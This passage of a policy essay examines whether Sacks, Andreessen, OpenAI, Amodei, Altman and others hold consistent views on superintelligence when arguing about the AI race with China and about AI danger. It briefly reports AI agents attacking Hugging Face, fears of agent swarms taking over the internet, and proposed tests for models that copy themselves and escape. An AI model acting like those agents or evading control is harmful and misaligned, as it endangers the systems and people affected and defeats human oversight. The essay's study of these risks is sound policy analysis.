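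The substitution also works in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. Sacks called this "concerning" because a Chinese model had, for the first time, taken first place on a leaderboard for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. He complained that the United States was hampering itself with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, the model also cost roughly 40 per cent less than the American systems it outranked, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. Kimi K3 was the kind of commercial competitor Sacks had described in his 2025 post, where he predicted that many customers would accept a slightly weaker open model for a fraction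 of the price and noted that China had gone "all-in" on such models.

He also compared AI with the internet, which he said America had won through "permissionless innovation". American companies came to dominate much of the internet, but their success didn't let the United States disarm its rivals, and China built large internet companies of its own. Someone who expected AI to bring a decisive advantage would be unlikely to choose that comparison.

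The market reading also explains why Sacks's reaction to competition changed. In 2025 he was pleased that several companies had models of similar ability, because he thought a balance of power would prevent any one AI from dominating. In 2026 he was alarmed when a Chinese company joined the group. One more competitor should have been welcome if the aim was to prevent dominance, but a cheap and capable Chinese model is bad news for an adviser who wants the world to buy American.

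In September 2026, Sacks answered Amodei and the other executives who wanted to slow down. If they didn't want to build "superintelligence", he wrote, they could agree among themselves not to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also wanted them to stop asking for an official approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. The same month, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quoted him saying of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic."

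He was replying to people who said they might build superintelligence, and arguing from their premise, so his use of the word doesn't mean that he expected it. But the reply fits poorly with what he had said in July. If slow approvals could lose the race to China, a voluntary slowdown by two of America's strongest companies might lose it too, since both cause delay.

Sacks may simply have been daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, knowing they wouldn't. He may also have been thinking about market share again. If the two companies slowed down, other American companies could take their customers, whereas a law would slow every American company. An adviser who thought the country was racing China to superintelligence would have been reckless to make the suggestion, even as a taunt. The advice was also harder to follow than he made it sound, because antitrust law restricts agreements between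 competitors to hold back their products, and he opposed the exemption that would have protected such an agreement.

Judging by these statements, Sacks is a consistent sceptic. That makes his argument less useful to anyone who relies on it, because it lowers the stakes of the race. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* responded to the 2025 post by recalling that Google was a newcomer when it took over a search market that had seemed settled. A country that loses customers can likewise win them back. A safety law would then lead to some lost sales and some delay, to be weighed against the harm it might prevent. A defender who clears Sacks of inconsistency by saying the race is about market share can't then oppose a safety law by saying the race is about national survival.

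### Marc Andreessen's essay of 2023

Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, when the public debate over whether AI could cause human extinction was new. He discusses both runaway AI and China in the essay, so a change of mind or a reporter's error can't explain any conflict between his views on the two.

Marc Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as "a profound category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, that it has no evolved desires, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Yet he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and proposed to meet it with Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose".

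The essay's passages on China and runaway AI are both compatible with any single estimate of how likely superintelligence is, even though the essay at first reads like a clear case of selective belief. Andreessen feared that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI to control its own population and then export the same methods through telecoms networks, development loans and popular apps. A government could do most of that with the AI of 2023. His dismissal of runaway AI doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives or how capable it becomes, because a machine that can't want anything can't want to kill people. He also accepted that people would use AI to do harm, and thought that existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with them.

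So the essay passes the test, but it has other weaknesses. A system doesn't have to be alive, or to want anything in the human sense, to pursue a goal in ways its makers didn't intend. A chess program pursues checkmate without desiring it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no evolutionary drive to do so.

Andreessen also applied different standards of evidence to different forecasts. He asked people who feared a catastrophe for a testable hypothesis and for what would prove them wrong. He did not ask the same of the claim that China might achieve global dominance through AI, although that is also a forecast of an unprecedented event. Demanding more proof for one forecast than for another is different from believing and disbelieving the same forecast, but it can bias policy in the same direction. Trump does something similar when he dismisses warnings because of who gives them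 but accepts a prediction of something bigger than the industrial revolution without questioning its source.

### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied on 13 March that American companies were approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake them by 2030. The company asked the federal government to shield AI developers from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, and offered a voluntary partnership with federal agencies in return. It also wanted the law to let American companies train models on copyrighted material. It warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones could not, but it wrote little in the reply about losing control of AI.

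OpenAI has written about the dangers of superintelligence elsewhere. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in February 2023, it wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world" and that an autocratic government with a decisive lead could do the same. That July it said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. In November 2025, eight months after the submission, it said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

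OpenAI consistently expected very powerful AI soon, making much the same forecast when it asked for lighter regulation as when it warned about extinction. Its request for lighter regulation left out the danger without denying it, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also did.

Still, the omission matters more in OpenAI's case than in the Commission's, because OpenAI had described the danger in very strong terms. It had plenty of room in a submission on national AI policy to explain how a voluntary partnership would guard against an outcome it had compared in gravity to a dictator's victory. A company can coherently fear extinction and prefer one federal system to fifty state ones, but it then has to explain why a voluntary system would be strong enough. In the submission, OpenAI explained why the United States should hurry but wrote very little about why it thought hurrying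 might be dangerous.

By September 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was publicly agreeing with Amodei that the industry should slow down. He had changed which policy he supported, but that doesn't show that the company's forecast had changed.

### What quotations can and cannot show

Trump, Sacks, Andreessen and OpenAI attract scrutiny because they are powerful and critics already suspect them of inconsistency, so these four examples can't show how common selective belief is. Even a clear contradiction from one of them would show only that it happens.

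The more often people talk about AI, the easier it is to find two of their remarks that seem to conflict. If a politician has made 40 remarks about the race with China and 40 about the dangers of AI, there are 1,600 ways to pair a remark from the first group with one from the second. If loose wording makes just one pair in 500 look contradictory by accident, someone searching for contradictions will find about three, which is enough for a damning article. To be fair, they would have to examine all 80 remarks, or a random sample of them, and report how many pairs did not conflict.

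Quotations of such statements can be less reliable than the quotation marks imply. On the day of Trump's UN speech, Stan could find no official transcript and noted that outlets had transcribed parts of it differently. Editors also cut the speech in different places. Kovac quotes Trump's line about the people who warned of global warming but stops before he turns to AI, while AFP includes the part about AI killing everyone. Someone who read only Kovac's version would know that Trump scorned his critics, but not that he was rejecting a prediction of extinction.

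Headlines can join remarks that the speaker made separately. In the headline on Bove's article, Sacks warns that America could lose the race because of pessimism, but in the sentence it draws on, he blamed 1,200 state laws. He also complained about pessimism in the same conversation, so the headline is a reasonable summary, but it shouldn't be analyzed as his own wording. Axios wrote in July that Sacks was presenting light regulation as "do-or-die" for American dominance. That phrase would count heavily against the market-share reading if Sacks had used it, but it is Axios's wording, and the words Axios quotes from him are milder.

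Speakers also adapt their words to their audience. Sacks was talking in Davos to the head of Salesforce, a large software company, and OpenAI was writing to an administration that had made its dislike of regulation plain. To suit an audience, a speaker may only shift emphasis or may make a claim they don't believe, and readers can't tell which from a quotation alone.

The most serious difficulty in showing that these remarks conflict is that few of them specify a probability. A critic needs one statement that sets a minimum probability for an event and another that sets a lower maximum for the same event, but most political language sets neither.

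| Words | Speaker | Probability the words imply |
|---|---|---|
| "will be bigger than the industrial revolution" | Trump | High, with no date |
| "things that won't happen" | Trump | Close to zero, for events he didn't name |
| "whoever wins AI wins" | Trump | None, because it doesn't say that anyone will win |
| "we could lose the AI race" | Sacks | Anything above zero |
| AGI is "overhyped" | Sacks | Lower than enthusiasts say, by an unknown amount |

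Only the first two rows provide firm grounds for criticism, and they concern different events. The other three can support at most a suspicion.

Quotations are more useful for showing which reasons a speaker has given in public, because readers can check those reasons against the speaker's other arguments. Sacks gave three signs that a rapid takeoff wasn't happening, so anyone can ask him whether those signs still hold and whether he would change his advice on both China and safety if they didn't. Trump's reason for dismissing catastrophe can be examined the same way. An interviewer could settle most of the remaining doubt by asking a speaker, once when discussing China and again when discussing safety, how likely it is that AI able to outthink any human will exist by 2030.

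## Statements that invoke superintelligence as a danger and dismiss the race

People who propose slowing AI development soon hear that China won't slow down. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave this reply on 8 September 2026, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Prominent advocates of a slowdown rarely respond by retracting their forecast of superintelligence, as someone who believed in it only as a danger would. Most respond with a claim about China or about controlling AI, and several accept that there is a race and plan for it.

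Clear cases of this pattern are therefore even harder to document than clear cases of race-only belief, although one essay comes close. This doesn't prove that campaigners reason better than politicians, because campaigners hear the objection about China often enough to have prepared an answer, and many publish long essays with room for it. A careless reply at a public meeting is less likely to appear in print.

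### Which replies fit a short timeline

Someone who expects superintelligence soon can dismiss the race in several ways without contradicting the forecast.

| Reply about China | Fits a short timeline? | What the speaker still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| China isn't trying to build superintelligence | Yes | What China intends, and why that won't change |
| China can't build it first | Yes | That a shortage of chips or skills will last long enough |
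| Neither country could control it | Yes | That attempts at control would almost certainly fail |
| It wouldn't affect the balance of power | No | Why a system that could kill everyone couldn't defeat an army |

The last reply fails because a system able to wipe out humanity would also be a devastating weapon for anyone who could direct it. A campaigner can still doubt that such a weapon would be decisive against a nuclear power, or say that a lead of a few months in today's chatbots matters little.

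The argument that a lead over China is worthless because superintelligence could not be controlled works only for people who are nearly certain that control would fail. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who agreed with much of what Coxon said, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger didn't say that a lead over China was worthless, and an estimate near 10 per cent would not support that claim. If a country has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, it has an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, and then it matters a great deal which country it is.

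Some dismissals of the race also sound more sweeping than they are. Ó hÉigeartaigh titled one of his papers *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, referring to the AI race. Yet in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote from it, he accepts as "plausible" that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He disputes that a race is already under way, but he doesn't deny that very powerful AI would affect who holds power.

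### Pausing first and racing if that fails

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible, has one of the most explicit plans for China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that a pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race "come what may", American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

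The group applies its forecast to chips in the same way. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the crucial period of an intelligence explosion will fall in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will still be catching up. It concludes that China might make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its sanctions poorly. Astral Codex Ten's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also supports preserving the American advantage in computing power. These writers believe in transformative AI consistently and want to slow down.

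A practical weakness of Lifland's plan is that the pause uses up the lead that the fallback depends on. If American companies were six months ahead and talks collapsed after eight months, the companies might resume work two months behind. Lifland thinks the risk is worth taking because making superintelligence safe would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead could provide.

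### An essay that comes close

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against American chip controls, comes closest to treating superintelligence as real only when it is a danger. It says that AGI and superintelligence have become "apparently achievable" much sooner than experts expected five years earlier. It quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and adds that these risks are much more pressing now. But when it discusses the advantage AGI might give China, it criticises American officials for fixating on an outcome with "only speculative timing and implications".

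The essay's call for an urgent safety agreement on AGI can be consistent with its view that AGI is too speculative to justify restricting chips, though a hostile reader might see a contradiction. Something speculative can still have a modest chance of happening, and that chance could justify safety talks, which cost little, but not chip controls, which the essay estimates would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The greatest danger the essay describes, that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were nearing AGI, also requires only that governments believe AGI is near.

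That defence is coherent, but the essay doesn't make it. It was long enough to state how likely AGI was and explain why the same estimate supported one policy and not the other. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell whether the author weighed the drawbacks or became more sceptical when the forecast supported a policy the author disliked.

### Is China racing to AGI?

The most common reason for dismissing the race is that China isn't racing, a claim people can check. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, collects official statements that support this claim. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people needed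 to be able to press a stop button. The leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025, include scientists who have warned of human extinction.

Since then the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, has gone further, with a November 2026 essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is evidence against the claim that Chinese officials regard loss of control as an American fantasy. Smith had argued two months earlier that somebody needed to make China "properly scared", but at least some people close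 to the party leadership evidently already were.

None of this shows that China is restraining its AI development. MIRI chose statements that signal willingness to cooperate, many of them from diplomatic speeches, where governments have good reason to sound responsible. A government can also fear losing control of AI and build it anyway, as American companies do. People who warn of an intelligence explosion think AI could become extraordinarily powerful, and that belief would also motivate a race.

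Chinese companies are competing. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and they list Alibaba with Meta among the established technology companies that want to build superintelligence. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, said that Chinese laboratories concentrated on efficiency because they lacked chips and capital, and were trying to keep pace with American ones. A laboratory that wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips would build the same cheap, efficient models that observers sometimes take as a sign that China wants useful products and has little interest in AGI.

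Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that the safety group Neo Research had placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro model three to six months behind the Western frontier in general abilities.

The word "China" can therefore mislead in the same way as "Washington". Some Chinese companies say they want AGI and follow the American leaders closely, but Rendall and colleagues found no clear public sign in October 2026 that the country was trying to reach superintelligence first. A campaigner can fairly say that nobody has shown that a Chinese crash programme exists. The claim that China isn't racing and Bessent's flat statement that the Chinese won't pause are both too strong. Bessent's statement predicts how they would answer a serious offer.

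In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports Chinese reactions to an essay by Amodei. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

### Dario Amodei's two arguments

Amodei has urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China and urged his own industry to slow down. In a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article, he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and used that forecast to call for strong export controls (Amodei, 2025). In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said the usual objection to safety laws, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, was "absolutely correct".

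In a January 2026 essay, he used one forecast to argue for both speed and caution. According to Semafor, he wrote that world-changing AI could be two years away, and that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him writing in the essay, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," and naming AI companies, including by implication his own, as the next tier of risk.

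Amodei came to want more caution during 2026. In June, he wrote that transparency laws and chip controls were not enough. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

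He also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, he wrote, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. Studying those models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models a far better subject and argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

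His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In the same essay, Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes his condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei wrote that those projects would risk misalignment and, if they avoided it, could "militarily dominate democracies". His argument in that passage relies on powerful AI being both dangerous and strategically important, so he is a consistent believer on the timing and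 power of AI.

Amodei's dates have slipped a little. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* why the deadline moved from 2026 or 2027 in Amodei's early essay to 2028 in Anthropic's May 2026 paper. Ding jokes that AGI is always two years away from being two years away. This is a fair challenge to Amodei's accuracy, but it doesn't make him selective, because he didn't use an early date when arguing about China and a late one when arguing about safety. His 2017 warning against a race isn't good evidence of selectivity either, since people can change their minds in eight years.

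### What critics of Amodei object to

Bauschard sees a deeper contradiction. He says Amodei describes AI as something that could escape human control when discussing safety, but as an obedient tool of the state when discussing China. The passage Bauschard quotes partly answers this, because it first mentions that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and then considers what they could do if they kept control.

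A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. In the passage about China, Amodei says American companies "are carefully preventing" the alignment risks. Elsewhere he says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if the attack had been its own. If American companies were already preventing these risks, he would have much less reason to ask them to slow down. He may mean that the companies would prevent the risks under his plan. Otherwise, he is more optimistic about American companies keeping control in the passage about China than in the rest of the essay.

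Amodei wants an extra year or two, but if Chinese companies are only three to six months behind, his condition allows a slowdown of only that length. The remaining 6 to 21 months would have to come from chip controls that lengthened the lead or from an agreement with China. His support for chip controls is therefore part of his safety plan, much as a long lead was part of Aschenbrenner's. An agreement would require cooperation from a government that he is trying to hold back.

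Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much computing power for AI, an advantage that would take China years to erase. The United States could therefore limit the computing power that laboratories spend on research, keep deploying existing models, and remain ahead in national power. This strategy would work better if power comes from using AI widely than if it comes from reaching superintelligence first.

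Chinese critics focused on the conflict between cooperating with China and containing it. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", and that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the eventual need to cooperate with China while trying to slow it down. Someone can want both without holding two different forecasts about AI. Pursuing both may still be bad diplomacy, and Ding, who welcomes Anthropic's interest in talking to China about safety, warns that tighter chip controls will undermine those talks.

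Other critics point to his interests. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These are good reasons to check Amodei's claims against other people's evidence, but they would apply equally to a speaker whose two arguments were consistent.

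Some people who share Amodei's fears think he still leans too far towards racing. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agrees with him about export controls but regrets his adversarial tone and what Mowshowitz sees as a commitment to race. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, on pacing, in which, as Lifland quotes him, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland expects much the same technology as Amodei and fears the same rival, but he thinks safety needs many years, while Amodei thinks one or two would help greatly. They disagree about how hard alignment is, and neither changes his view of that when discussing China.

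### The employees' statement of July 2026

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

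The statement says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It treats the race as real, saying that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories ask for help because of that pressure, so their case would be much weaker if they thought the race was imaginary.

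Only the shared text can count as the group's view. Seventy-six signatories, about 6 per cent, added personal comments, which differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that nobody will leave unilaterally. Christian Ryan of Anthropic says that an American-backed effort matters for "the liberties of the free world". Laura Weidinger of Google begins with the condition that AI really will be as transformative as electricity, a much lower standard than superintelligence.

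According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics called the statement naive about China and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The statement addresses the second complaint by citing competition. The charge of naivety is only partly fair, because the signatories asked for the means to slow everyone down, not for America to slow down alone. But unlike Lifland's plan, the statement doesn't specify what should happen if China refuses to take part.

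### Sceptics who doubt both

Ding is consistent in his doubt about timelines. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, those with uses throughout an economy, and found that they took a long time to change national power. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics and much less through dramatic new weapons. He therefore rejects Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy new AI abilities "in weeks, not years".

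He applies this forecast to chip controls. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the controls are less useful and have more time to backfire, because China can build its own chip industry in the meantime. He is also less worried than Anthropic about the danger. He doubts that AI will help hackers more than defenders, and calls Anthropic's Mythos model a wake-up call that also showed how well protected many of Mozilla's systems already were.

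Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because businesses and institutions are slow to adopt new methods, and they would rather make society resilient than plan for a sudden loss of control. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay is weaker evidence about the race than about the danger. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that America's pursuit of superintelligence is making it fall behind in the competition that matters, which is to put AI to use.

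Slow adoption is a better argument against the race than against the danger. An army has to buy, test and learn to use a new system before it gains much from it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them. A person could therefore consistently expect dangerous AI soon and doubt that it would quickly change the military balance. This distinction is weaker for cyberattacks, because a swarm that could take over the internet without orders would be a formidable weapon for a government that could direct it.

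The sceptics' argument is weakest on automated research. Ding concedes that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, but replies that even a three-person OpenAI team that had AI write all its code spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the results. Ding made this point before Amodei reported that AI's role in building its successors had sharply accelerated progress. If the acceleration lasts, sceptics will have to revise their views of both the race and the danger to be consistent.

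### Critics who call AGI hype

A critic who calls AGI a marketing story could still treat it as a real prospect only when arguing about its dangers. This would happen if the critic dismissed AI companies' forecasts when the companies asked for help against China, then cited the same forecasts as a reason to regulate those companies.

The online essay *AGI Hype* avoids this. It argues that talk of AGI helps companies raise money and distracts from copyright, transparency and concentrated power. It also compares outcomes with and without AGI to show why companies might prefer policies aimed at it. If AGI arrives, the effect on the industry is unclear whatever the policy. If it doesn't, rules written for AGI leave companies free to profit from ordinary AI, while rules for ordinary AI would restrain them.

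The essay explicitly takes no position on when or whether AGI will arrive, and it accepts that AGI could catch societies by surprise if their policies covered only ordinary AI. It attributes governments' neglect of safety to their belief that AGI is a strategic asset, without endorsing that belief. So it never relies on the forecast it criticises. Its weakness is that it assumes rules aimed at AGI would be loose. A limit on the computing power companies may use for research, for example, would restrain them as soon as it took effect, even if AGI never arrived.

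## Congressional testimony and a count of members' statements

A witness before Congress may have to answer questions about China and about catastrophe within a few minutes. Both answers go into the same record, so a reader can compare them without pairing remarks from different years or wondering what an editor cut. Members and other witnesses can also object to a vague answer.

When Sam Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, then told the senators that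 he didn't think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman said only after this that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but he still named no particular catastrophe.

Hearings are also flawed evidence. Each member gets only five or seven minutes, and many spend part of that time on a speech. The chair chooses the subject, and a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" encourages witnesses to talk about speed.

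### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would impose if they could. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences, including his own company's. He also proposed that models pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape "into the wild", and that independent experts audit the results.

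Altman's licensing proposal didn't depend on a short timeline. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 didn't need a licensing agency. He wanted licensing later, as the industry headed towards AGI, which he said "may take a long time", though he wasn't sure. When Senator Lindsey Graham said that no world organisation would get this right without dealing with China, Altman answered that some controls had to apply globally. He had already told Senator Richard Durbin that America's power over AI companies and the chip supply would help it set standards for other countries. In 2023, he treated foreign competition as a reason to extend regulation abroad.

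Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on the race with China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, describes his audience as largely friendly and deferential. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much it would harm the race if America followed Europe and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*, lightly edited). Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST, the federal agency for technical standards, to set AI standards. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*).

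A licence to release a model is a form of prior approval, so Altman seems to have called his own proposal disastrous, though he may have been rejecting something broader. His 2023 licence would have covered only models above a threshold, while Cruz had in mind the European Union's rules and a failed California bill. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said a few minutes later that he didn't think even his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval. Lima-Strong's introduction overstates the reversal by describing Altman as rejecting proposals for developers to vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman told another senator at the same hearing that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process.

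Altman's explanation of "disastrous" dealt mostly with other obstacles, such as limits on training data and on building infrastructure. He later gave a more relevant example, saying that OpenAI releases some new products late in the European Union because a model has to go through a long process there first. The delay hurts European customers, but OpenAI has already built the model by then, so the example doesn't show that approval slows research.

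OpenAI's own forecast makes the reversal harder to explain. In 2023 Altman thought AGI might be far away and wanted a licence ready for it. In March 2025, eight weeks before the Commerce hearing, his company told the White House that American firms were approaching AGI. If a licence was worth having for a distant AGI, it should have been worth more for a near one. Suppose a licensing system is worthwhile when

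*p* × *b* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that AGI arrives while the system is in force, *b* is the harm the system would then prevent and *c* is its cost. If *p* rises from 10 to 30 per cent, someone who supported the licence before and opposes it now must think that its cost has more than tripled relative to its benefit. Those percentages are invented, but any rise in *p* has the same effect: only a higher cost or a smaller benefit can justify the change.

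Altman did give a reason of that kind when Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," he answered, but he said it could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this "as I've learned more about how the world works". His concern was about governments, and it would hold whether AGI was near or distant. It answers the charge of selective belief, but only weakly, because he didn't tell Schatz what he had learned or what should now guard against the dangers that the licence was for.

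The race Altman described in 2025 was also mostly commercial. He said AI would be at least as big as the internet, and that he wanted the whole world to use American chips and services such as ChatGPT. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) calls AGI a "weakly defined term" and sets a modest standard for it, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". He did not exaggerate AI in these remarks to frighten senators about China. His view of regulation changed between the two hearings, and it had changed again by September 2026, when he agreed with Dario Amodei that the industry should slow down. This looks like a change of mind, because his statements varied more by date than by topic.

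A person's timeline also doesn't determine what they think of regulation. Marcus told the 2023 hearing that AGI might be 50 years away. He still wanted a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before a company released an AI system to 100 million people, because chatbots were already producing made-up accusations and dangerous advice.

### How the race became an argument against regulation

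Congress's attitude toward regulating AI changed along with Altman's. In 2023, Durbin called the hearing historic because he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Two years later, Cruz complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported testing rules and government guidance.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the reasoning behind this shift the "Regulation Sacrifice". People who accept it think that each month gained in AI development does more for national security than any safety rule could, so a country should win first and regulate later. Abiri finds this reasoning in a series of hearings. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 a technology trade group told senators that too much regulation would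 hand an advantage to "authoritarian nations". In 2025 Representative Gary Palmer told a House committee that America was in "an arms race with China" over AI. On 22 May 2025, two weeks after Altman's second hearing, the House passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said that America would lose the race to China without the moratorium, but it didn't become law.

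This argument doesn't depend on AGI, as the Facebook example shows. Few of the speakers whom Abiri quotes say how powerful they expect AI to become, so citing the race to oppose regulation doesn't show that they believe selectively. Amodei was more specific in July 2023, when he warned senators of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years and also said that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Abiri thinks this framing encourages acceleration, but Amodei at least applied the same forecast to both dangers.

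Abiri's main reply to the Regulation Sacrifice is that a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months, so a country that gives up its safety rules gains only a brief advantage. A supporter of racing could answer that a lead of a few months would be decisive during an intelligence explosion, but that answer depends on superintelligence arriving soon.

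### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned three witnesses for about 100 minutes. The hearing's title, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), suggested a focus on the AI race with China, but the committee's transcript shows that members kept returning to loss of control. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, they showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

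Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, began by arguing that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "necessary, but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right. He described powerful AI as something like "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he thought companies could build by late 2026 or early 2027. Members then asked him about a wide range of policies, and a few of his answers included a date or a length of time.

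| Subject | Clark's timing |
|---|---|
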